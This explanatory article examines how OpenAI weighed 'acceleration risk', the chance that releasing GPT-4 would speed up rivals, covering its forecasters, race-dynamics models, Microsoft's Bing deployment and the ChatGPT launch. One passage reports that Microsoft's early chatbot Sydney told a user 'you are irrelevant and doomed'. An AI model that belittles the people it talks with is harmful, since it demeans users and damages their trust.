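# How AI developers weigh the risk that releasing a model speeds up their rivals

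## How can releasing a model speed up a developer's rivals?

An AI developer's release choices are when to release a finished model, how widely to publicize it, who may use it and at what price, and how much to publish about how it works. These choices also affect the developer's competitors, though public debate mostly concerns what users might do with the model. Competitors learn from the release, win or lose customers because of it, and may change their own plans, for instance by shortening safety testing to launch earlier than they had intended.

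The problem is most serious for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers usually publish a system card with such a model, describing its risks, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. In the March 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that it had recruited forecasters to help it study how the launch might affect other developers. It called the danger of speeding them up "acceleration risk".

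Holding a model back also has drawbacks. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2026) defends iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models so that society can adjust to each level of capability before the next one arrives. He now thinks the company's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a 2019 model, was misplaced. A developer that worries about its rivals has to weigh that concern against what it expects to learn from users.

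### What the term covers

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card, defines acceleration risk as the risk that racing between developers lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and shortens AI timelines. In this field, "timelines" means how long AI will take to reach some level of ability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), or systems that outdo humans at most economically valuable work.

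Shorter timelines are harmful only if the extra time would have been useful. People who worry about them think it would, because safety research and lawmaking both take years. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend.) If he is right, a release that shortens the timeline leaves less time to solve those problems.

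These harms often occur together, but one can occur without the others. Suppose a rival's model will finish training in June regardless of what other developers do. A launch elsewhere in March leads the rival to cut its planned testing from two months to two weeks. Its customers get the model six weeks sooner and less well tested, but nobody reaches a new capability any earlier. If a developer instead publishes a training method that halves the computing power a model needs, rivals might reach the next level of capability months early while still running every test they had planned. Norms can also spread when nobody is rushing. If a respected company launches without outside testers, smaller firms may conclude that outside testing is optional. A developer that tracked only its rivals' training progress would therefore miss much of what worried OpenAI.

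Two later surveys of AI risk use narrower terms. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat race dynamics as a "risk amplifier" rather than a separate kind of catastrophe, because the pressure to deploy before adequate testing makes misuse, accidents and other risks more likely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts over three rounds to rate 24 risks. One was "competitive dynamics", a race in which developers or states build and deploy AI quickly, making them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5, the same as the risk from dangerous capabilities themselves. They put the chance that it causes catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, at 16.6 percent if companies and governments carry on as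 they are, and at 10 percent or less with pragmatic countermeasures. These figures are averages of expert opinion, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against.

### The channels from a release to a rival

The simplest thing a rival learns from a release is that something can be done. A company deciding whether to pay for a very large training run can now see an example of what the money buys, where before it had to guess. This is called the demonstration effect, and it works even if the developer reveals no trade secrets. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. It also reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of the model's errors in predicting text, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. That is valuable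 to anyone about to pay for a large run, because it means that small, cheap runs can give some indication of how the large one will perform.

A developer can influence when rivals see proof that an ability is achievable by timing the release, and how many people notice by limiting publicity. Publicity probably matters less than timing when the ability is new and easy to try, since users will spread the word themselves.

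Whether such knowledge is dangerous depends on what rivals do with it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so a team can make up for weak capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. The enmity *e* measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which each team's safety level is the best one for it given what the others are doing.

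With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the formulas give total safety and no chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is one in three. If both teams know both capabilities, it is 5 in 12, or about 42 percent. In that case the winner sets its safety at *Δ/e* (or at 1, if that is smaller), where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up, so a winner with a narrow lead can choose less safety. A public launch with published test scores moves the teams part of the way from knowing only their own capability to knowing each other's.

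But Armstrong and his co-authors note that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.4, public knowledge lowers the risk from about 82 percent to about 73 percent. Their model does not include calendar time, and no team in it becomes more capable by watching another. It therefore addresses only falling safety standards and cannot be used to estimate how many months a launch would take off anyone's timeline.

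A release can also speed up rivals in a more ordinary way, by changing how many customers they have. A competitor that loses business to a new model has a reason to respond quickly with whatever is nearly ready. The number of customers it loses depends mostly on the new model's price and how many people can use it. A cheap model open to everyone may take a great many, while one open to a few hundred testers takes hardly any. A new model can also send customers to rivals. When OpenAI examined GPT-4's effect on international stability, it concluded that the most likely effect was more demand for competitors' products in other countries. Presumably some people see what the American model can do and want one made in or near their own country. A rival that gains customers this way has more money for development, so it may speed up just as much as one that is losing them.

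A launch that sells well also gives investors evidence that there is a market, and if they then fund other developers, the money pays for chips, data and researchers. The money could also go to the leader, which might then buy up those scarce resources first. Anthropic was valued at $800 billion in April 2026, on a par with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026). Investors have clearly backed more than one company, though nobody could trace a valuation like that to a particular release. The publicity and commercial terms of a launch have some influence on investors, but it is hard to see how a developer could earn large sums from a model without investors finding out.

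Techniques are easier to withhold. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing both safety and "the competitive landscape". Of the choices a developer makes about a release, how much technical detail to publish most directly affects whether rivals learn its techniques. Secrecy slows imitators, but it also keeps outside scientists from examining the work, and it may become a norm that other developers copy. OpenAI said it planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on this trade-off. Unpublished methods can still spread through scientists who pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people carry in their heads, which OpenAI listed among the things that can speed up AI development.

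A rival can also train its own model on a released model's answers. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 suggests why this is worth doing. To reduce invented facts, OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 answer a prompt, list the errors in its answer and rewrite the answer without them. They then used the pairs of better and worse answers as training material. An outsider with enough access could collect answers from a released model in much the same way, without seeing how the model works inside. Restricted access, higher prices and limits on heavy use make this slower and more expensive. Training on these answers would mostly help the outsider catch up faster, since a model has no obvious way to overtake another just by learning from its answers.

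Helping a rival catch up is different from speeding up progress at the frontier. A developer's capability lead is the time a rival would need, without the release, to field an equally capable model. If that lead is two months, the release can bring the rival's equivalent model forward by at most two months. It may still affect the rival's next model by changing the rival's funding or plans. Delay is the only release choice that affects every channel at once, and it does so by postponing their effects.

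### A different kind of acceleration

Developers also use "acceleration" to mean AI systems speeding up AI progress by doing AI research. Later safety frameworks set thresholds for this kind of acceleration, which they call AI R&D acceleration. The GPT-4 system card describes a modest early case. OpenAI used the model to sharpen the category definitions for its content filters and to help label their training data, and found that it could build filters for new kinds of content faster than before. This involved no competitor and could have happened even if GPT-4 had never gone on sale. An example of acceleration risk would be a competitor responding to the GPT-4 launch by releasing its own model three months earlier than planned and dropping a round of outside testing to do so.

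OpenAI conflated racing between developers with AI speeding up AI research from the start. It wrote in the card's section on economic impacts that AI might speed up the development of better AI systems, and referred readers to the section on acceleration for more. That section covers racing, forecasts and international demand, but not AI doing research.

Confusing the two problems matters because fixing one can leave the other unchanged. A developer that postpones a launch for six months gives its rivals less to react to, but its own researchers can keep using the model in the meantime. If the model is good at research, the company may end the delay further ahead than it began.

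### Where the worry came from

In its 2018 Charter, long before GPT-4, OpenAI said it feared that the final stage of AGI development might become a race that left developers too little time to make their systems safe. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

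The promise applies only to a rival that is ahead near the end of the race. It doesn't address how OpenAI's own launches might affect rivals before then. In the same document, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence over the outcome, which is a reason to keep pace with other developers. It also expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less of its research, as happened with GPT-4.

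OpenAI repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post from February 2023, and quoted it again in a footnote to the GPT-4 system card's discussion of acceleration. Altman's principles of April 2026 contain no such promise, only a looser expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

For background on acceleration risk, OpenAI pointed readers of the card to *Racing to the Precipice*. Three of its own researchers, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, had already given a fuller account of the same worry in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They describe a race to the bottom that can happen without ill will. One company spends less on safety to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut their safety spending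 too. The companies end up roughly where they would have been if none had cut, but with more dangerous systems. This is a collective action problem because all the companies would prefer the careful outcome, but each has a reason to spend less on safety.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which make a company pay for more of the harm its product does. AI developers face weaker versions of all three. Until that changes, much depends on whether the companies can cooperate. By cooperation, Askell and colleagues mean maintaining an acceptable level of safety work while competing on everything else. They expect this to be easier when developers trust each other, when all of them gain a lot if everyone is careful and lose a lot if no one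 is, and when a company risks little by being careful alone and gains little by cheating.

The weak point in the argument is the assumption that being first is an advantage, which Askell and her colleagues concede may be wrong. Companies that enter a market late can use the leader's research for free, see what customers want and wait for the rules to settle, and in many industries those advantages have outweighed the leader's. The easier it is to learn from a released model, the more a release helps rivals catch up, but the less any of them gains by rushing to be first. Askell and her colleagues did not predict which effect would be stronger in AI. They presented their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage.

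## What did OpenAI assess before releasing GPT-4?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* covers twelve risk areas, including privacy, cybersecurity, weapons proliferation and acceleration. The published account of the acceleration assessment is section 2.12, which is roughly 300 words long, with four footnotes. OpenAI recruited forecasters to predict how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect acceleration risk, and it separately evaluated how the model might affect international stability.

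OpenAI wrote that it worried about both the development and the deployment of systems like GPT-4, but it asked the forecasters only about deployment. Rivals may also react to news that a developer is training a large model, or hire away the people who trained it, but decisions about the launch would not affect either.

### What OpenAI asked the forecasters

OpenAI gave three examples of what it varied in its questions: the timing of the launch, the communications strategy and the method of commercialization. The forecasters may have considered other features. They made conditional forecasts, which predict an outcome assuming a particular choice is made. In an invented example, forecasters estimate how likely a rival is to launch a comparable model by March 2024 if OpenAI releases GPT-4 in March 2023, and how likely if OpenAI waits until September 2023. The difference between the two estimates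 is the predicted effect of waiting.

OpenAI judged the forecasters' expertise by their numerical track record in forecasting competitions. It chose its red teamers, the outside specialists who tried to make GPT-4 misbehave, for their research or experience in fields such as chemistry and cybersecurity. This difference makes sense because a chemist can judge whether the model's instructions for making a compound would work, but nobody has a comparable qualification in how AI companies will respond to a launch. A good forecasting record at least shows that someone's probabilities tend to be accurate across many subjects. It doesn't show that they know much about how AI companies plan their products, and OpenAI did not mention whether any of the forecasters had worked in the industry.

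OpenAI acknowledged that its red teamers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably influenced how they interpreted some risks. It published no similar description of its forecasters, although a panel drawn from the same countries might have known little about developers in China, for example. The red teamers had access to early versions of GPT-4, but OpenAI didn't say whether the forecasters had tried the model. They would presumably have wanted to know how good it was before predicting how rivals would react.

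The forecasters predicted what OpenAI called "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk. Forecasters need outcomes that somebody can check later, such as "a named rival publishes no safety report with its next model"; "safety standards decline" is too vague. Some parts of acceleration risk are much easier to turn into indicators than others. Launch dates are public, but the number of weeks a competitor spends on testing usually isn't, and the spread of bad norms is even harder to measure.

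OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about whether the forecasts covered every part of "acceleration risk". OpenAI asked about that risk, which it defined to include falling standards and bad norms, but it reported what would reduce "acceleration". The shorter term may just be shorthand. If it isn't, the results concern only how fast rivals move, not how carefully they work.

### What the forecasters predicted

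The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration. OpenAI named two of them: delaying the launch by six months, on top of the time already spent on safety work, and publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 in 2020. It didn't name the others or say which of these two would help more.

It also reported no specific result for commercialization. The forecasters may have expected prices and terms of access to make little difference, or a more restricted launch may have been among the changes that OpenAI didn't name. A developer deciding whether to sell a model to a few hundred businesses or to everyone would want to know which, because restricting sales would help only in the second case.

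The forecasters predicted what would happen if OpenAI delayed the release, and nothing in the published account suggests that they recommended a delay. Anyone recommending one would also have to consider its drawbacks. Users would go six more months without the model, OpenAI would lose revenue and the chance to learn from real use, and a less careful developer might launch first. Two forecasters could agree about how much a delay would slow rivals and still disagree about whether it was worth it.

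OpenAI qualified the finding about publicity, saying it had learned from its own experience with recent launches that keeping quiet may do little to reduce acceleration risk, particularly when a model's abilities are new and easy to try. It did not say whether the forecasters agreed. It also did not name the launches, but it probably had in mind ChatGPT, which it released in late 2022. ChatGPT reached a hundred million users in two months, according to a video played on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization.

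GPT-3 is a slightly odd point of comparison for a launch in March 2023, because ChatGPT had made OpenAI far better known by then. The forecasters may have answered before ChatGPT came out, which would also explain why OpenAI had to add the lesson about quiet launches itself. This is a guess, because OpenAI did not publish the date of the forecasts. The date matters because a forecaster who had seen how competitors responded to ChatGPT would have had much better evidence about how they might respond to GPT-4.

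### The evaluation of international stability

In its other piece of work, OpenAI aimed to measure GPT-4's effect on international stability and to identify structural factors that intensify AI acceleration. These are features of the world that speed up AI development regardless of what any single company does.

OpenAI judged that GPT-4 would most likely affect international stability by increasing demand for competitors' products in other countries, but it did not say how large the increase would be or how it would make the world more or less stable. Foreign companies with more customers could plausibly attract support from their own governments, which would then treat AI as a matter of national rivalry. But demand could also grow without much government interest, in which case the main effect would be commercial.

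OpenAI wrote that it had found a lengthy list of structural factors that can speed up AI development, and published four of them:

- government innovation policies
- informal alliances between states
- tacit knowledge that scientists pass to one another
- existing formal export control agreements

Governments can pay for research and computing power, and friendly states can share technology. Export controls are more surprising, because governments usually adopt them to slow other countries down. They could have the opposite effect if a country that cannot buy advanced chips abroad spends heavily on making its own. An agreement between allies might also direct scarce technology to its members, whose developers would then move faster. OpenAI gave no explanation, so it is unclear whether it had either possibility in mind.

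OpenAI could not change any of these factors by launching GPT-4 differently, but knowing about them might still help a forecaster. For instance, if a foreign government is already paying for a large national AI program, delaying GPT-4 may not slow that program much. OpenAI did not say whether it gave the list to its forecasters.

### Who did the work

OpenAI's technical report credits Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker under the heading "acceleration forecasting". OpenAI named no leader for this work, although it did for many other parts of the project. It also credited all four as in-house adversarial testers and as contributors to the system card and the analysis of the model's broader effects.

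These four probably ran the exercise and recruited other people as forecasters, though some of the four may also have made forecasts. OpenAI thanked 41 outside testers by name but did not thank anyone as a forecaster.

Sarah Shoker is the most likely author of the international stability evaluation, though OpenAI never said who carried it out. Lawfare's *Sarah Shoker*, a contributor biography, describes her as the leader of OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, which studied how AGI might affect international security and global stability. She is also the only person the report credits with red teaming on non-proliferation, international humanitarian law and national security.

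Kokotajlo was known for his predictions about AI before he joined OpenAI. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI hired him for its policy team about a year after he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that forecast the next several years of AI. Fortune (2024) reported that he joined in 2022 and quit in April 2024. The credits include no further detail about what Hickey or O'Keefe did on the assessment.

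None of the four, and none of the forecasters, seems to have published a first-hand account of the exercise, though a passing remark in a long interview would be easy to miss. Kokotajlo could not speculate freely in public while he worked at OpenAI. When he left, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and, according to 80,000 Hours, gave up millions of dollars in equity so that he could speak openly about safety. He is therefore freer than many former employees to criticize the company, but he may still have a duty to keep its internal documents confidential, presumably including the forecasts.

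### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates. It published too little for anyone else to judge how reliable the first estimates were.

The most damaging omission is the indicators. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 without the further delay, so any forecasts for a launch without it could now be scored. For example, if the forecasters gave a 70 percent chance that a rival would match GPT-4 within a year, that forecast could be compared with what happened. The forecasts for a September launch can't be scored, because that launch never happened, but good scores on the first set would be some reason to trust them. Without the indicators, outsiders can't check either set or tell whether the forecasters considered safety standards.

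OpenAI also didn't say how many forecasters took part or whether they agreed. One person changing their mind can move the average of a panel of three much more than that of a panel of thirty. "Forecasters predicted" could describe a unanimous view or the average of a group in which several people expected a delay to make no difference.

Small panels are not unusual in this kind of work, and their results can still be informative if readers know the panel's size. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, published a pilot survey of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records (METR, 2025). In one question, METR asked them to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. The survey concerned AI R&D acceleration rather than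 competitors' reactions to a launch, but METR reported what it asked and how many people answered, so readers can decide how much weight to give the results.

Without the probabilities and the size of the predicted effects, readers know only that the forecasters expected less acceleration. Suppose the forecasters thought a March 2023 launch would lead a rival to match GPT-4 in March 2024. They might have expected a six-month delay to push that back by five months, giving the world that much longer to prepare, or by only a week, which would help very little. Users would wait half a year for the model in either case, and both forecasts would fit OpenAI's description. Readers also can't compare the options without the figures. If a quieter launch would have achieved most of what a delay would, it might have been the better choice, since users would not have had to wait.

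OpenAI was more forthcoming about its predictions of GPT-4's abilities. Before the model finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It divided all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and published a plot of the results for one group. It reported that most of its predictions had been accurate, but that GPT-4 had done worse than expected on the easiest group.

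OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep some of the acceleration forecasts private. Questions about particular competitors, or about prices OpenAI was still considering, could have revealed its plans. The size of the panel, or a rounded estimate of how many months a delay would gain, seems less likely to have helped a competitor.

OpenAI also didn't publish in advance how large a predicted reduction in acceleration would justify a longer delay. In the system card's conclusion, OpenAI argued for a precautionary principle for more capable models, under which developers would need assurance that a system above a safety-critical threshold is safe enough. It proposed no such threshold for acceleration. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI considered the forecast and decided that the benefit of waiting was too small, or no forecast would have persuaded it to wait.

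## Did the assessment change how GPT-4 was released?

There is no public evidence that the forecasts changed anything about the launch. In the system card, OpenAI called acceleration risk "one of the reasons" it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing GPT-4. It didn't name any decision that it made differently because of what the forecasters predicted. The main events happened in this order:

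- August 2022: OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and began recruiting outside experts to test it.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on the weaker GPT-3.5.
- February 2023: Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. It ran on GPT-4, though Microsoft did not say so at the time.
- March 10, 2023: OpenAI's staff ran adversarial tests on the version of GPT-4 they were about to launch.
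- March 14, 2023: OpenAI launched GPT-4 under its own name.

OpenAI probably used "finished training" to refer to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text. It kept adjusting GPT-4's behavior for months afterwards, so the model it had in August differed from the product it sold in March.

### Six months or eight months

When the card came out, readers copied its passage about acceleration into online discussions. In the version they quoted, OpenAI had spent "eight months" on this work. OpenAI later changed the figure to six. It also said in a new footnote that it had begun some safety work even earlier, such as testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The footnote does not include a reason for the change.

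Both six and eight months are defensible. OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the card that it had been working on GPT-4 and its deployment plan since early August, a little over seven months before the launch, or eight if August and March both count as whole months. Counting six months back from the launch gives mid-September, so OpenAI may have left out the first few weeks. Early August is also six months before Bing's chatbot appeared, but this could easily be a coincidence.

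Whichever figure is right, it measures how long OpenAI worked on the model after training, not how long it held back a model that was ready to sell. To work out how much delay the worry about rivals caused, one would need to know when OpenAI would have launched without it. OpenAI's sentence is consistent with either a short delay or a long one. If the engineers and testers needed until the end of February anyway, concern about acceleration added two weeks at most. If the model was good enough to sell in December, that concern could have added three months.

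Much of the work OpenAI did in those months would have been necessary even if it hadn't cared about racing, because a company would still want most of the resulting improvements before charging people for the model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. It also used a copy of GPT-4 to grade answers against written rules, so it could reward the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. By the end, according to OpenAI, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out abusive text, it produced toxic answers 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5.

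The forecasts are even less likely to have caused the six-month wait. The forecasters predicted what would happen if OpenAI waited "a further six months", so the original six months were presumably already planned when they answered. Their forecasts could have led OpenAI to postpone the launch beyond March, but it didn't.

The months of testing might also have reduced acceleration risk by setting an example. OpenAI's definition of the risk includes the spread of bad norms, and a leading company that tests a model for half a year and then publishes the model's failures may encourage others to do the same. The card was more candid than most product announcements. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) called it "unusually explicit". But OpenAI also released ChatGPT halfway through this period, and rivals may have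 learned more from that release than from the testing.

### The delay and the publicity

Waiting another six months would have moved the launch to September 2023. OpenAI explained why it doubted that a quieter launch would help much, but it gave no reason for not waiting. Perhaps its leaders thought that after half a year of work, more waiting would achieve little, or that it would achieve a good deal but not enough to justify the delay.

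OpenAI launched GPT-4 with considerable publicity. Its president, Greg Brockman, demonstrated the model on video, showing it writing text and code and interpreting images. The company published a technical report of nearly a hundred pages, including the system card, and released its testing software so that anyone could look for weaknesses in the model.

Competitors could also see from the report how far behind they were. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with the best published results on seven benchmarks and named the models GPT-4 had beaten, including Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4 percent right. The best previous score was 70.7 percent for a model tested in the same way, and 75.2 percent for one specially tuned for the test. A specially tuned model scored higher than GPT-4 on only one of the seven benchmarks, a reading test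 called DROP.

It is harder to say whether the GPT-4 launch was louder than the GPT-3 launch in 2020. Reporters would have covered a new model from the maker of ChatGPT however the company announced it. But OpenAI could have left out the video and the comparison with named rivals and still sold the model.

OpenAI did limit access at first. It released only text input, although GPT-4 could also interpret images, and it restricted who could use a version that could take in about 50 pages at once. Competitors may have lost slightly fewer customers in the first weeks as a result. OpenAI didn't connect these limits with acceleration, and a shortage of computing power or unfinished safety work on images could explain them just as well.

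### The technical details OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's secrecy about how it built GPT-4 probably did more to slow rivals than anything else about the launch. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the details and didn't mention the forecasters. A company that wanted only to protect its profits would have withheld the same details, so the secrecy isn't good evidence that the assessment had any influence.

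OpenAI was careful about what it revealed in the report's account of predicting GPT-4's performance. It had trained much smaller models and fitted the equation *L(C) = aC^b + c* to their results, where *C* is the computing power used in training, *L* is the model's final loss, and *c* is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. OpenAI published the form of the equation and a graph showing that the curve had predicted GPT-4's loss almost exactly. It withheld the values of the constants and scaled the graph so that GPT-4's computing power equaled 1. Competitors could therefore see that the method worked, but not how much computing power GPT-4 had needed.

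Outsiders soon tried to estimate how much computation OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. One reader posted an estimate online that started from a report that OpenAI's supercomputer had 25,000 chips, each capable of about 300 trillion operations a second. Assuming that the chips ran at half that speed for 90 days, the reader calculated a total of roughly 3 × 10^25 operations, almost ten times the amount used to train PaLM. The reader guessed the number of days from when OpenAI had supposedly trained its other models, so the total could be far off.

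Another reader argued that such guesses are little use to a company deciding whether to spend a billion dollars. The reader said exact formulas would have been far more valuable, especially with a list of failed experiments, and might have sped up a new competitor by months or years. The argument is reasonable but applies mainly to companies starting from behind. A developer such as Google already had researchers who could work out most of the methods themselves, and it could tell from the benchmark scores alone that a better model was possible.

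### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November

OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after it finished training GPT-4. It was still testing GPT-4 at length, partly out of concern about starting a race, and ChatGPT did a great deal to start one. OpenAI described its forecasting exercise for GPT-4 but mentioned no similar study for ChatGPT. It may have thought ChatGPT didn't need one because the underlying model was older and less capable. If so, it was judging the risk by how advanced the model was, but ease of use and publicity turned out to matter at least as much.

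Altman has defended the launch of ChatGPT as a way to let the public get used to AI. *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, a 2023 magazine profile, quotes him as having "zero regrets" about the release, which he considered a great public service. The alternative, he said, was for OpenAI to build the technology out of sight. This is the usual argument for iterative deployment. It is a reason to release a chatbot at some point, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI did so in November 2022 instead of waiting a few months to launch with GPT-4.

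Some outsiders suspect that OpenAI was itself reacting to a competitor. Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, had by then built but not released a chatbot called Claude. One commenter on an internet forum guessed that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and been impressed. The commenter gave this only about a 30 percent chance and offered no direct evidence, so it deserves little weight. If it were true, Anthropic would have sped up a rival without releasing anything, and a forecast based only on release choices would have missed the effect. Another commenter replied that the public excitement came from OpenAI's decision to release its chatbot, whatever its employees had heard about Claude.

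### Microsoft's early use of GPT-4

OpenAI also didn't have full control over when GPT-4 reached the public. Microsoft has said that OpenAI showed it a new, much more capable model in the summer of 2022, and that this led its staff to explore adding the technology to Bing. When the Bing chatbot appeared in February 2023, International Business Times' *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that it ran on the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw later confirmed that the company first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023.

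Microsoft, OpenAI's closest partner, was using GPT-4 to provoke Google, although OpenAI had recruited forecasters to find out how to avoid provoking rivals. Fortune (2023) reported in February that Microsoft hoped its moves would make Google "come out and show that they can dance".

The two companies also differed on how much testing a product needs before launch. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said that month that a company can't perfect a product in a lab and has to "get it out and test it with people", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. International Business Times also repeated a claim by the website IT Home that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the Bing launch and that Microsoft had ignored the warning. This claim is second-hand, and the warning it describes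 seems to have been about an unfinished product, with no mention of Google's likely reaction.

It is harder to say what the forecasters' six-month delay would have achieved because Bing was already using GPT-4. Waiting until September 2023 would have kept the model out of ChatGPT and away from the software companies that wanted to build on it. But Bing's users would have kept using it unless Microsoft withdrew the chatbot or switched it to a weaker model, and Google would still have had to compete with it. OpenAI didn't say whether the forecasters knew about Microsoft's plans. If they didn't, they probably overestimated how much a delay would help.

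Microsoft may have given users access to GPT-4 even earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the four people OpenAI credited with its acceleration forecasting, told the New York Times in June 2024 (in an article republished by the NZ Herald) that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. The two companies had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before their public release. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. According to him, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely.

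Shaw denied this at the time. He said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the release in early 2023.

Other evidence makes Kokotajlo's account plausible but doesn't settle the matter. On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023), which found the complaint, couldn't verify the exchange but noted that it resembled what Bing's users were seeing three months later. Microsoft said that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020, and that the feature was based on "earlier models". The feature could have used several models over those two years, and by November 2022 Microsoft had known about OpenAI's new model for months.

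A small, unadvertised test would have had little effect on competitors, who probably didn't know about it. It matters more as a sign of whether OpenAI could have enforced a delay if it had wanted one. The safety board was the obvious body to enforce it. Microsoft has said that the two companies set up the board's review process in 2021, that certain levels of capability triggered a review, and that GPT-4 went through one. It described the process as focused on safety and alignment and did not mention how a launch might affect other developers. Even a review that worked as intended might therefore have approved GPT-4 without anyone asking whether its release would speed up rivals.

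### Whether OpenAI ignored the forecasts or got them too late

OpenAI gave concern about racing as a reason for its months of safety work, which implies that the concern had some effect on the launch. This may well be true, since people who worry about a race are likely to be more patient with testing, even if they can't say how many weeks the worry added. But OpenAI's account only describes its general attitude, which it could have had without recruiting any forecasters.

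Critics can point out that the forecasters expected a delay to reduce acceleration and that OpenAI launched anyway. Kokotajlo's later comments to the New York Times fit this view. He said that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down, and that in 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend more time guarding against AI's risks. According to Kokotajlo, Altman said he agreed, but not much changed. Kokotajlo was well placed to know, but by the time he said this he had left the company and was campaigning against its practices, and he wasn't talking about the acceleration forecasts in particular. Showing that OpenAI overrode its assessment would require evidence that somebody used the forecasts to argue for a delay and lost, and no such argument has become public.

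The assessment may also have come too late to matter much. By March 2023 ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted a chatbot, and Microsoft was openly challenging Google, so competitors already had reason to hurry without GPT-4. On this view, OpenAI should have assessed the ChatGPT launch, because the best opportunity to avoid a race had passed by the time it was deciding about GPT-4.

This account probably explains more than the other two, but it has limits. ChatGPT gave competitors a reason to build chatbots quickly, but it was the GPT-4 launch that showed them a model could score 86 percent on MMLU and that OpenAI could predict the results of a very large training run from small ones. A delay would have kept this from them for longer.

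How good this excuse is depends partly on when the forecasters answered. If it was in the autumn of 2022, they were predicting for a calmer industry, and OpenAI had some reason to think the benefit they predicted from waiting had shrunk by March 2023. If it was in February 2023, they had already seen ChatGPT's success and Microsoft's challenge to Google, and still expected that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration.

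## Which other release decisions weighed the effect on rivals?

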